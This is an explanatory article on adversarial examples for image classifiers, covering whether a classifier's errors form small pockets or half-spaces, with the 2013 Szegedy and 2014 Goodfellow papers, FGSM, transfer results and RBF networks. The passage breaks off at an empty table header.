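# Adversarial examples: do a classifier's errors fill small pockets or half-spaces?

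## Classifiers, errors and distance in high-dimensional input spaces

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly now gets it wrong. For example, a program that recognises a panda names some other animal after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and described such inputs as lying in rare "pockets" of the input space. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that they fill broad regions, because neural networks behave almost like linear functions. The disagreement is about the shape of the set of inputs on which a classifier errs. The input space has thousands of dimensions, so intuitions from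 two and three dimensions are unreliable, but school mathematics is enough to follow the argument.

### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is therefore a point in a space of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. Researchers usually scale the coordinates to lie between 0 and 1. Images in MNIST, an older collection of grey handwritten digits, have 784 coordinates. We write n for the number of coordinates.

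A classifier takes such a point and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category. Most neural networks then apply the softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The classifier's answer is the category with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores tie, and crossing it changes the answer.

Calling an answer wrong requires a right answer, which takes some care to define for an image that no camera took. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, introduce a "ground-truth classifier", an idealised human who can label any input and has an extra label for nonsense. An adversarial example must then lie within a stated distance of its original, the ideal human must give both the same meaningful label, and the trained classifier must get the original right and the altered copy wrong.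 Experimenters mostly just assume that a perturbed copy keeps the label of its original, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) does. This assumption is harmless for small changes but less reliable for large ones, because enough change will make a picture of a cat meaningless.

The error set E consists of all inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. The distance d from an image to the nearest point of E is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong label.

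The size of a perturbation can be measured in two ways here. Its l2, or Euclidean, length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. Its max norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The two can differ greatly. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255, the smallest step in ordinary 8-bit storage, gives a max norm of 0.004 and an l2 length of 0.22. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 makes both equal to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the max norm because a classifier should not respond to changes too small for the sensor or file format to register. The geometry below uses l2 length, for which angles and perpendiculars have their familiar meaning.

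### Looking for the nearest error

Finding d exactly means finding the shortest perturbation that makes the classifier's answer wrong while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) notes that this problem is in general NP-hard for neural networks, which means no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore use the gradient to search for a short perturbation. The gradient is a list of n slopes, one per coordinate, that give how fast some quantity changes as each pixel value changes. If the quantity is a wrong category's score minus the right category's score, a small step along the gradient is, to a first approximation, the quickest way to make the classifier err. Researchers then compute the gradient at the new point, step again, and repeat.

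*AttackBench* (2024) distinguishes two versions of this procedure. A fixed-budget search sets a maximum perturbation size and looks for the most damaging perturbation within that limit. The best-known example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which pulls the perturbation back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside. A minimum-norm search looks for the shortest perturbation that causes an error. The algorithm in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) does this by alternating gradient steps with adjustments to the permitted radius, so that the radius approaches the distance to the decision boundary.

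Every version of the search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error. Finding an error with a perturbation of length 0.3 proves that the nearest error is at most 0.3 away, but the search may have missed a closer one. Errors may also exist when a search finds none. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, run a pool of searches and keep the shortest perturbation found for each image. This tightens the upper bound, but a shorter perturbation may still exist.

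Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how loose this bound is in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used a network small enough to permit proofs, with fewer than 100 hidden units, trained on MNIST to 97% accuracy. For each of ten images, they targeted the nine wrong digits, giving 90 targets, and used a gradient search to find a first adversarial example for each target. They then used Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about small networks, to determine whether any input with the target label lay within a given radius, and repeatedly halved the uncertain range until it was narrower than 0.001.

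In the max norm, Reluplex finished on 38 of the 90 targets. For those targets, the provably nearest adversarial examples were on average about 12% closer than the ones gradient search had found, and in many instances 30% or 40% closer. The search had stopped at a local minimum, a point from which every small step gives a worse result although a better point exists elsewhere. Starting the search from random nearby points did not help much. It did help to start with a small step towards the true nearest example, but that requires already knowing where that example is.

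A gradient search used to map error regions could miss a tiny, isolated region that no slope leads to. On this one small network, the proofs turned up no errors drastically nearer than those found by gradient search, which is mildly reassuring. But this is weak evidence about networks with millions of weights, and Reluplex ran out of time on more than half the targets.

### Half-spaces, pockets and a third shape

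The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The total is w·x + b, where x is the image and w is the list of weights. The inputs whose total is zero form a hyperplane, the n-dimensional counterpart of a flat sheet, and everything on one side of a hyperplane is a half-space. If the image shows a cat and, as in the shortcut above, every altered copy also counts as a cat, the error set is the entire half-space on the "dog" side. The shortest path from x into it is perpendicular to the hyperplane, along a direction called the normal, and Petersen and Zech give its length as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the l2 length of w.

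With ten categories, a linear classifier has nine such boundaries around the correct region, one for each wrong label, and the error set is the union of nine half-spaces. The boundary closest to a given image usually matters most near that image, so researchers tend to describe the error set as a single half-space. For neural networks, the claim is only that the error set resembles a half-space at the scale of the perturbations people study, not at every distance from the image.

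A pocket, by contrast, is a small error region surrounded on all sides by correctly labelled inputs. Any straight line that enters a pocket soon passes back into correct territory, whereas a line that has crossed into a half-space never leaves it. Goodfellow and colleagues drew nearly the same contrast, between broad regions and "fine pockets".

Their paper also describes a third shape, often left out of debates over the first two, in which errors surround a small correct region. According to one caption, correct classifications occur only on a thin manifold, a lower-dimensional sheet on which the natural data lie, while most of the rest of the space consists of adversarial examples and "rubbish" inputs that a person would not put in any category. As support, they fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, and in 98.35% of cases the network gave some digit a probability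 above one half. This is good evidence of misplaced confidence far from the data, but weaker evidence about the error set as defined here, because noise has no correct label.

"Pocket" and "half-space" each bundle together answers to three questions that can come apart:

- How large is the error region?
- How flat is its boundary?
- How many directions lead into it from the original image?

How far an error region extends, how flat its boundary is and how many directions from the image enter it are separate properties. A slab between two parallel hyperplanes has flat sides and is unbounded sideways, but a line crossing it head-on may leave it after a short distance. A narrow cone with its tip towards the image is also unbounded, but few directions enter it. Every direction enters the unbounded region outside a ball centred on the image, but that region's boundary is curved. Finding errors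 far out along one direction therefore shows how far the region extends along that line, but does not yet show whether its boundary is flat.

Size is ambiguous in high dimensions, because a region can be nearly as wide as its neighbour and still have a negligible fraction of its volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2^3072, a number with more than 900 digits.

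Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give a more exact measure of flatness, the curvature of the decision boundary. For each point on the boundary, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature is one divided by the smallest radius among these balls. A ball of any size can touch a hyperplane without crossing it, so a half-space has a boundary with zero curvature.

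### Why random changes must be so much longer

Suppose the boundary is flat and the image sits at distance d from it. Walk straight along the normal and you arrive after a length d. Now walk at an angle θ to the normal. Each unit of walking brings you only cos θ units nearer the boundary, so you arrive after a length t for which t cos θ = d, that is,

t = d / cos θ.

A path at 60 degrees to the shortest one is twice as long. At 90 degrees the path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it, and beyond 90 degrees it leads away from the boundary.

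We can represent a random direction by an arrow of length 1 with coordinates v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, with the axes turned so that the first points along the normal. The cosine of the angle θ between the arrow and the normal is then v₁. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1 and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/n, and the typical size of v₁ is 1/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, where n = 3,072, this is about 0.018, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. In high dimensions, almost every direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. By the rule above, the walk then has length d√n, so a random change has to be roughly √n times as long as the best one, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10. In three dimensions the factor would be 1.7, which may be why the effect is surprising.

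Fawzi and colleagues proved this scaling for flat boundaries and extended it to gently curved ones. For any single direction, the factor of 55 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and their own bounds are wide. Half of all directions point away from the boundary and reach it only if one also allows steps backwards along the same line, as they do. Under a normal approximation to v₁, the median distance is then about 82 times d, and one direction in twenty reaches the boundary within 28 times d.

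They also treated a case between random and worst-case perturbations, in which an adversary may choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. The adversary then needs a perturbation √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full n-dimensional space. If m is a hundredth of n, that is only ten times as long.

Experiments with random changes mostly use Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every coordinate, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each number's square averages σ², so the n squares sum to about nσ² and the noise has a typical length of σ√n. For σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072 that length is 5.54, and about 95% of samples fall between 5.4 and 5.7, so noisy copies of an image lie close to the surface of a sphere around it. Along any one direction fixed in advance, however, the noise moves the image by only about σ,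 here 0.1, which is smaller than the noise's full length by the same factor of 55. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) confirms that the √n scaling also holds for Gaussian noise when the classifier is linear with randomly chosen weights.

A classifier's noise error rate is the share of noisy copies it gets wrong. Reasoning about this rate requires the normal distribution function Φ, where Φ(t) is the probability that a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t. Φ(0) is one half, Φ(−1) is about 0.16 and Φ(−2) is about 0.023. Ford and colleagues later used Φ to predict the distance to the nearest error from the noise error rate.

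The √n factor also limits what random testing can reveal about the shape of the error region. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image's nearest error lies 0.3 away across a flat boundary, so that the error region is a half-space. A random perturbation of length 5, nearly seventeen times the shortest distance, reaches that region only if its direction has a cosine of at least 0.06 with the direction to the nearest error. That is more than three times the typical size, and only about four random directions in 10,000 have a cosine that large. Someone who tried a thousand such perturbations could easily see no errors and wrongly conclude that they lie in small pockets.

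## 2013: adversarial examples explained as rare pockets

The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues reports that adversarial examples exist. Its other finding, about whether single units inside a network respond to recognisable features, is not relevant here. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2024) made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences. The paper's explanation of adversarial examples has held up less well than its finding that they exist.

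### The search and its results

For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation r such that f(x + r) = l, where f is the classifier and every pixel value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. They approximated this by minimising a weighted sum:

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

The loss falls as the network gives label l a higher probability. Raising c favours shorter perturbations but makes them less likely to change the answer, so they varied c to find a short one that still did. They did the minimising with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates from recent gradients how the slope is changing. They noted that the method is exact for a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. The loss is not convex for networks with hidden layers, so the distances found for those networks are upper bounds on the shortest distance.

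Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on small classifiers for MNIST digits and on two larger networks, AlexNet and QuocNet. AlexNet is the convolutional network that won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. QuocNet has about a billion weights and learned without labels from some ten million YouTube images; they trained a car detector on top of it. They report always finding an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. AlexNet labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich", and over 64 images the average change was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

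These sizes are root-mean-square changes per pixel, or the l2 length divided by √n. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so √n is 28 and a change of 0.058 has an l2 length of about 1.6. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a root-mean-square change of about σ, so the noise and adversarial changes in the following table can be compared directly. The linear classifiers have no hidden layers and differ only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The sigmoid networks have two hidden layers of smooth, S-shaped units. The autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, has a classifier on top.

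| MNIST classifier | Errors on unaltered training images | Average adversarial change | Errors under noise of 0.1 | Errors under noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Sigmoid, 100 + 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
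| Sigmoid, 200 + 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder, 400 units | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The adversarial changes always fooled the classifier they were made for. On the two sigmoid networks, noise more than one and a half times as large as those changes caused no errors. The linear classifiers made about as many errors with noise of 0.1 as they did without noise.

### Pockets that random sampling misses

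Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling inputs around an image. If so, adding adversarial examples to the training data might fill in the pockets, and the researchers tried this on MNIST.

The noise results show that errors make up a very small share of the inputs around a typical digit, but not that the errors lie in small, enclosed regions. If the smaller sigmoid network had a perfectly flat boundary at its average distance of 1.6, a noisy copy with σ = 0.1 would have to land 16 standard deviations out to cross it. A half-space would therefore also produce an error rate of 0%.

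With the larger noise, σ = 0.3, the same flat boundary is 5.4 standard deviations away. That predicts about one error in 30 million copies, but the network misclassified 5% of them. Some digits may lie much closer to the boundary than average, or the boundary may bend towards them. The published averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) analyses a simple model in which random sampling fails in the same way. The two classes are balls of radius 1 with centres 2ε apart, and a flat decision boundary runs between them. The balls overlap, so the classifier makes some errors. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, so the chance of drawing a misclassified point shrinks exponentially with the dimension n. By n = 10,000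 it is practically zero. But nearly every point is only about ε from the boundary, and the region beyond it is a half-space.

### How far each layer can stretch a small change

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how a tiny change to the input could become a large change in the output. For each layer k they looked for a number Lₖ, called a Lipschitz constant, such that the layer never stretches the difference between two inputs by more than that factor:

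‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖,

where φₖ(x) is the layer's output for input x. The layers act one after another, so the whole network can stretch a difference by at most the product L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K. Many layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights and then replace negative results with zero. The replacement never moves two points further apart, so Lₖ is at most the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For AlexNet they calculated 2.75 for the first layer and between 3.12 and 11 for the other seven. The product of all eight is about 790,000.

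The true figure may be far lower than this upper bound, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. They added that the calculation does not explain why the same examples fool different networks. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014), a set of slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the explanation is unpersuasive because L describes the whole function, while adversarial examples concern its behaviour near particular images. The bound also does not determine the shape of the error set, since a steep linear function has a large L and its errors fill half-spaces.

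### "Much like the rational numbers"

The paper's closing discussion contains a stronger statement. Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could do well on new images when there was an error right beside almost every one of them. A "possible explanation", they wrote, was that adversarial examples have extremely low probability and so rarely turn up in a test set, but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A set is dense if every ball, however small, contains one of its members. The rational numbers, or fractions, are dense on the number line because every interval contains infinitely many of them. But they take up no length, so a number picked at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1.

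Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into an explicit classifier. It labels numbers as positive or negative, and is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. It scores 100% on randomly chosen test numbers, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to each of them, all of which it misclassifies.

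An ordinary neural network cannot behave like this, because its scores are continuous: a small enough change to the input changes them by as little as one likes. Suppose that at image x the right category's score leads every other score by a margin m. A perturbation r changes the list of scores by at most L‖r‖ in l2 length, which can reduce the lead by at most √2 · L‖r‖. Every input within a distance of

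m / (√2 · L)

of x therefore gets the right label, and the error set is not dense near x. The bound of 790,000 for AlexNet guarantees a radius of only about a millionth of m. That is useless as protection, but it is enough to refute density.

The other half of the analogy with the rational numbers fails for the same reason. If a wrong category has a strictly higher score than every other category at some input, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that input. The errors therefore have volume, unlike the rational numbers.

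Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, gave a version of this argument and presented it as a refutation of the dense-set hypothesis. They considered an idealised model that averages over many networks and labels all its training points with certainty. Their lemma shows that each training point is surrounded by a ball in which the model still gives the right label with high probability. The proof needs only continuity and a confident, correct answer at the training point, so it does not depend on the idealised setting.

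Some of these error-free regions are large enough to measure. In the max-norm searches that Carlini and colleagues completed, the nearest input with the target label was on average 0.038 away, or nearly ten steps of an 8-bit image. Each of those proofs excludes only one wrong digit, but Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, excluded every wrong digit at once. They rewrote a network as linear constraints plus yes-or-no variables that record which units are switched on. A solver then either finds an error within a given distance or proves there is none. For one MNIST classifier, they found errors within a max norm of 0.1 for 4.38% of test images and proved there were none for the rest. That classifier was trained to be robust, so ordinary networks will usually have smaller error-free regions.

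The 2013 explanation still holds in part: there are errors within a short distance of nearly every natural image, although they make up a tiny fraction of the inputs at that distance. The calculation for the sigmoid network shows that errors that fill a half-space also fit this description.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples appear, and they left the question to future research. At the Carnegie Mellon meeting, one participant pointed out that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set with no effect on its average error. The presenter agreed but wished him "good luck proving" that such a set existed.

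### Where would the pockets come from?

Tanay and Griffin's main complaint was that nobody had explained what would create the pockets, or why training would produce a rule as strange as their rational-number classifier. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that the high non-linearity of deep networks made the pockets possible. A very non-linear function can have small pockets of wrong answers, but this does not explain why training would put one next to nearly every image.

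The Carnegie Mellon slides contain a possible, partial explanation for why errors near the data can survive training. Even ten million images are few for a space with so many dimensions, so there are large gaps around every training image, and ordinary training does little to control what the network does at small scales inside those gaps. But this explanation applies equally to a broad region of errors that begins just beyond the data, which is close to what Tanay and Griffin later proposed.

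The pocket account's lack of a mechanism is a weakness, but hardly a decisive one, because rival accounts have not settled the question either. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism" behind adversarial examples.

### Results in the paper that fit pockets badly

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. On the first half they trained network A, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and network B, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. On the second half they trained network C, built like A. They made adversarial examples for each network from the test images and tested them on all three networks. Finally, they lengthened every perturbation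 to 0.1 without changing its direction and tested the examples again.

| Test images altered by | Size of change | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Attack on B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Attack on C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Attack on A, lengthened | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
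| Attack on B, lengthened | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Attack on C, lengthened | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

With perturbations at their original length, few adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on different halves of the data. The error rates were 5% to 8%, against a little over 2% for noise. Lengthening the perturbations raised the error rates to 22% to 50%, while noise of the same size still caused under 3%. If each network had its own scattering of tiny pockets, two networks with no training images in common would rarely have them in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues later called transfer "especially surprising" if errors tile the space like the rational numbers. The pocket explanation could still hold if the digits determine where pockets form, since both halves contain the same kinds of digits. Szegedy and colleagues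 suspected a link of this kind between a network's blind spots and its data.

The lengthened perturbations are harder to reconcile with small pockets. The search had stopped close to the first error it could find, and these perturbations went 60% to 70% further in the same direction. That should have taken many of them out of small pockets, but each network still misclassified every example made for it. So in these directions, the error regions were more than half as deep as their distance from the image. The experiment did not test how much further the regions extended or how wide they were.

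The linear classifiers' error sets are unions of half-spaces, so they cannot have pockets. Yet the linear classifier with weak weight decay had its nearest errors at an average distance of 0.062, between the two sigmoid networks at 0.058 and 0.065, and noise of 0.1 caused it no additional errors. It was a worse classifier, with 7.4% errors on test images against about 1.6% for the sigmoid networks, and two error sets can be equally close to the data without having the same shape. But its results show that errors can be this close to the data, and this hard to hit at random, without forming pockets.

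## 2014–2015: the linear argument and the half-space view

Goodfellow and colleagues started from linear classifiers, which the pocket explanation fits badly. Their new account partly revised Goodfellow and Szegedy's own earlier view, since both had worked on the 2013 paper. It requires neither pockets nor unusual non-linearity. They argued that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a weighted sum can change a lot even if each of its inputs changes only slightly.

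### Small changes that add up

Suppose a linear classifier computes a score w·x, and a high enough score produces the wrong answer. An adversary may change each pixel value by at most ε. Changing the i-th value by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ, which is largest when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The most damaging perturbation is therefore ε·sign(w), where sign(w) has +1 for every positive weight and −1 for every negative one. It raises the score by

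ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the mean absolute weight.

If the adversary instead picks the signs by tossing coins, most of the gains and losses cancel. Each term is then +εwᵢ or −εwᵢ with equal chance, so it averages zero and has a variance of ε²wᵢ². The variances of independent terms add up, so if all the weights have the same size m, the total has a standard deviation of

εm√n.

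For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072. Suppose m = 0.1 and ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The best choice of signs raises the score by 1.2, while random signs typically move it by 0.022, which is smaller by a factor of √n, or about 55. Both perturbations have an l2 length of 0.22, so only their directions differ. If the correct class leads by 1, the best signs change the classification, but random signs would have to move the score by 46 standard deviations to do the same.

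The distance to a flat boundary in a random direction exceeds the shortest distance by the same factor of √n. The match is not exact, because ε·sign(w) is the best perturbation under a max-norm limit, whereas the shortest perturbation in l2 length points along w. If the weights follow a bell curve, the two directions are about 37 degrees apart, and the sign perturbation must be about 1.25 times as long as the shortest one.

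Andrej Karpathy's 2015 blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example with ten inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. The score starts at −3, which the classifier converts into a 5% probability for class 1. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score adds 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the score becomes 2 and the probability 88%. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations of directions bring the score above zero, so choosing directions at random succeeds about 1% of the time with ten inputs, and practically never with thousands.

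Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect a kind of "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in ordinary pictures. A linear classifier responds to whatever pattern lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the image are far stronger. They concluded that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, because the change in its score, εmn, grows in proportion to n while no pixel changes by more than ε. Tanay and Griffin later objected that the original score also grows with n.

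The size of the weights matters too. Karpathy trained a linear classifier on 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs and fooled it by adding a fraction of the "goldfish" weights to a picture. When he penalized large weights more strongly, fooling the classifier required noticeable changes to the picture, and accuracy fell from an already low 3.0% to 1.6%. Both classifiers had the same n, so dimension alone did not determine how vulnerable they were.

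### From linear scores to neural networks

Most parts of a neural network are close to linear, although the whole network is not a linear function. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Even the S-shaped sigmoid is almost straight in the middle, and engineers tune sigmoid networks to operate mostly in that range because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation".

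The proposal suggests a quick attack. Let J be the loss, which rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability, and let g be its gradient at the image x. If the network is nearly linear around x, then

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η.

The right-hand side has the same form as the linear score, with g in place of w, so the best perturbation within the limit is

η = ε·sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes one gradient and takes one step, whereas the L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many of each. It also tests the hypothesis, because if the score bent sharply between x and x + η, the slope at x would poorly predict the score at x + η, and the attack would often fail.

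It mostly succeeded. In the table below, the softmax classifier is a linear model with ten outputs, and the convolutional maxout network is a maxout network designed for photographs.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Errors after one step | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
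| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On an ImageNet photograph, a step of ε = 0.007 changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The MNIST steps are large. An ε of 0.25 on all 784 pixels has an l2 length of 7, more than four times the average of 1.6 that the 2013 search needed on a small sigmoid network. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the size by arguing that an MNIST pixel effectively records only "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits. In the 2013 experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which has a slightly greater l2 length, made that sigmoid network misclassify only 5% of digits. The networks differ, but the gap between 5% and the 89.4% error rate at ε = 0.25 is wide enough that the direction of the step, rather than its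 size, must account for most of it.

### How the half-space follows

The paper claims that adversarial examples "occur in broad subspaces". A perturbation η need only have a positive dot product with the gradient and a large enough ε. The summary adds that "the direction of perturbation, rather than the specific point in space, matters most".

Goodfellow and colleagues do not use the word "half-space", but the claim implies one. Let s be the right category's lead over a particular wrong category at image x, and let h be the gradient of the wrong category's score minus the right one's. If the scores are exactly linear, a perturbation η changes the lead to

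s − h·η,

and the wrong category wins whenever h·η > s. The perturbations that satisfy this inequality form a half-space.

Every direction with a positive dot product with h therefore eventually leads to this error, but "large enough" omits that a typical direction needs a step about √n times as long as the best one. The word "subspace" is also imprecise, because in linear algebra it means a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat sheet through the origin, not a half-space.

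The statement about direction is exactly true of a linear classifier with two categories. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so one pattern of pixel changes works on every image in a category, as long as the step is long enough to overcome the correct category's lead. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, which is such a classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s. Adding a fixed pattern to the images of one digit and subtracting it from those of the other, with ε = 0.25, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A network's gradient varies from image to image, so a fixed pattern should carry over less reliably to other images.

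Goodfellow and colleagues looked for pockets directly by moving an image of a 4 different distances ε along its fast-gradient-sign direction, both forwards and backwards, and recording the maxout network's ten logits. The logits changed almost linearly with ε, with a few visible kinks. The network classified the image as a 4 only in a short stretch around the original, and beyond that the wrong classifications were stable over a wide range of ε. *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later article by Goodfellow about common misconceptions, shows a similar trace for a photograph of a car, in which the logits are again linear far from the data.

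These traces are evidence against small pockets, because the line would have left a small pocket soon after entering it. But they cover only two images, along one line each. The far ends of the lines are also weak evidence about errors, because the inputs there no longer look like a digit or a car and have no correct label. The stretch just past the boundary is the informative part, because a person could still recognize the image there and the network was already consistently wrong.

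### Why different models make the same mistakes

The linear view could also explain transfer. Suppose two linear classifiers have weights of the same size m but agree on the sign of only 60% of them. A sign perturbation for one classifier then helps at 60% of the other's weights and hurts at 40%, for a net change of 0.2 × εmn. With the CIFAR-10 numbers above, that is 0.24, a fifth of the change in the classifier under attack but eleven times the change from random signs. This change grows in proportion to the length of the perturbation, which fits the 2013 result that few adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on different halves of MNIST until Szegedy and colleagues lengthened the perturbations.

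Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the weights would agree because networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same training set. That classifier comes out much the same when trained on different subsets of the data, because learning algorithms generalise.

They tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and giving the ones that fooled it to two shallow models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which behaves much less linearly. The softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label for 54.6% of the examples, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. Much of this gap arises because the two shallow models make errors at different rates. When both models in a pair were wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network agreed with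 it 54.3% of the time. These figures imply that about 65% of the examples fooled the softmax classifier and about 29% fooled the RBF network.

Agreement of 84.6% is far above the 11% expected from picking one of nine wrong digits at random, but chance is a lenient standard because any reasonable classifier, linear or not, may be more likely to label a damaged 4 as a 9 than as a 0. The RBF network is a better comparison because it would share such confusions, and it still agreed much less often. It also agreed with the softmax classifier in 53.6% of cases, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the RBF network itself has "a strong linear component", though shared confusions between digits would produce the same figure. They claimed only that linearity explains "a significant proportion" of the transferred mistakes.

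### Networks that respond only near a template

Each RBF unit stores a template μ and responds according to how far the input is from it:

p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)).

The matrix β makes the exponent zero at the template and more negative further away. An RBF unit's response so peaks at the template and fades in every direction, while a linear unit's score rises without limit in one direction.

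With ε = 0.25, FGSM made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of MNIST digits, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples, in the sense that they have low confidence". Under the definition used here, an adversarial example only needs to get the wrong label, so these networks are not immune.

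An RBF network's error regions may be similar in shape to a linear classifier's. Suppose the network has one template per category and the same β for all of them. Two categories tie where their exponents are equal. Both exponents contain the term xᵀβx, which cancels, and the remaining equation is linear in x. The boundary is then a hyperplane, and the errors beyond it fill a half-space, as they do for a linear classifier. The difference is in the network's confidence deep inside that region. The RBF result is therefore good evidence that linear units cause confident mistakes, but weaker evidence about where the mistakes lie.

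RBF units resist the attack but generalise poorly, because they do not tolerate significant transformations of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every one that was non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data. They saw a tension between the linearity that makes models easy to train and the non-linearity that helps them resist perturbations.

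Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, found less tension on an easier task, telling 4s from 5s. They used support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier that can be linear or curved depending on a function called the kernel. They scaled every image to an l2 length of 1 and measured how long a perturbation had to be to change the answer. For random perturbations, they recorded the greatest length at which no more than 1% changed the answer.

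| SVM | Test errors | Average shortest perturbation found | Average random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
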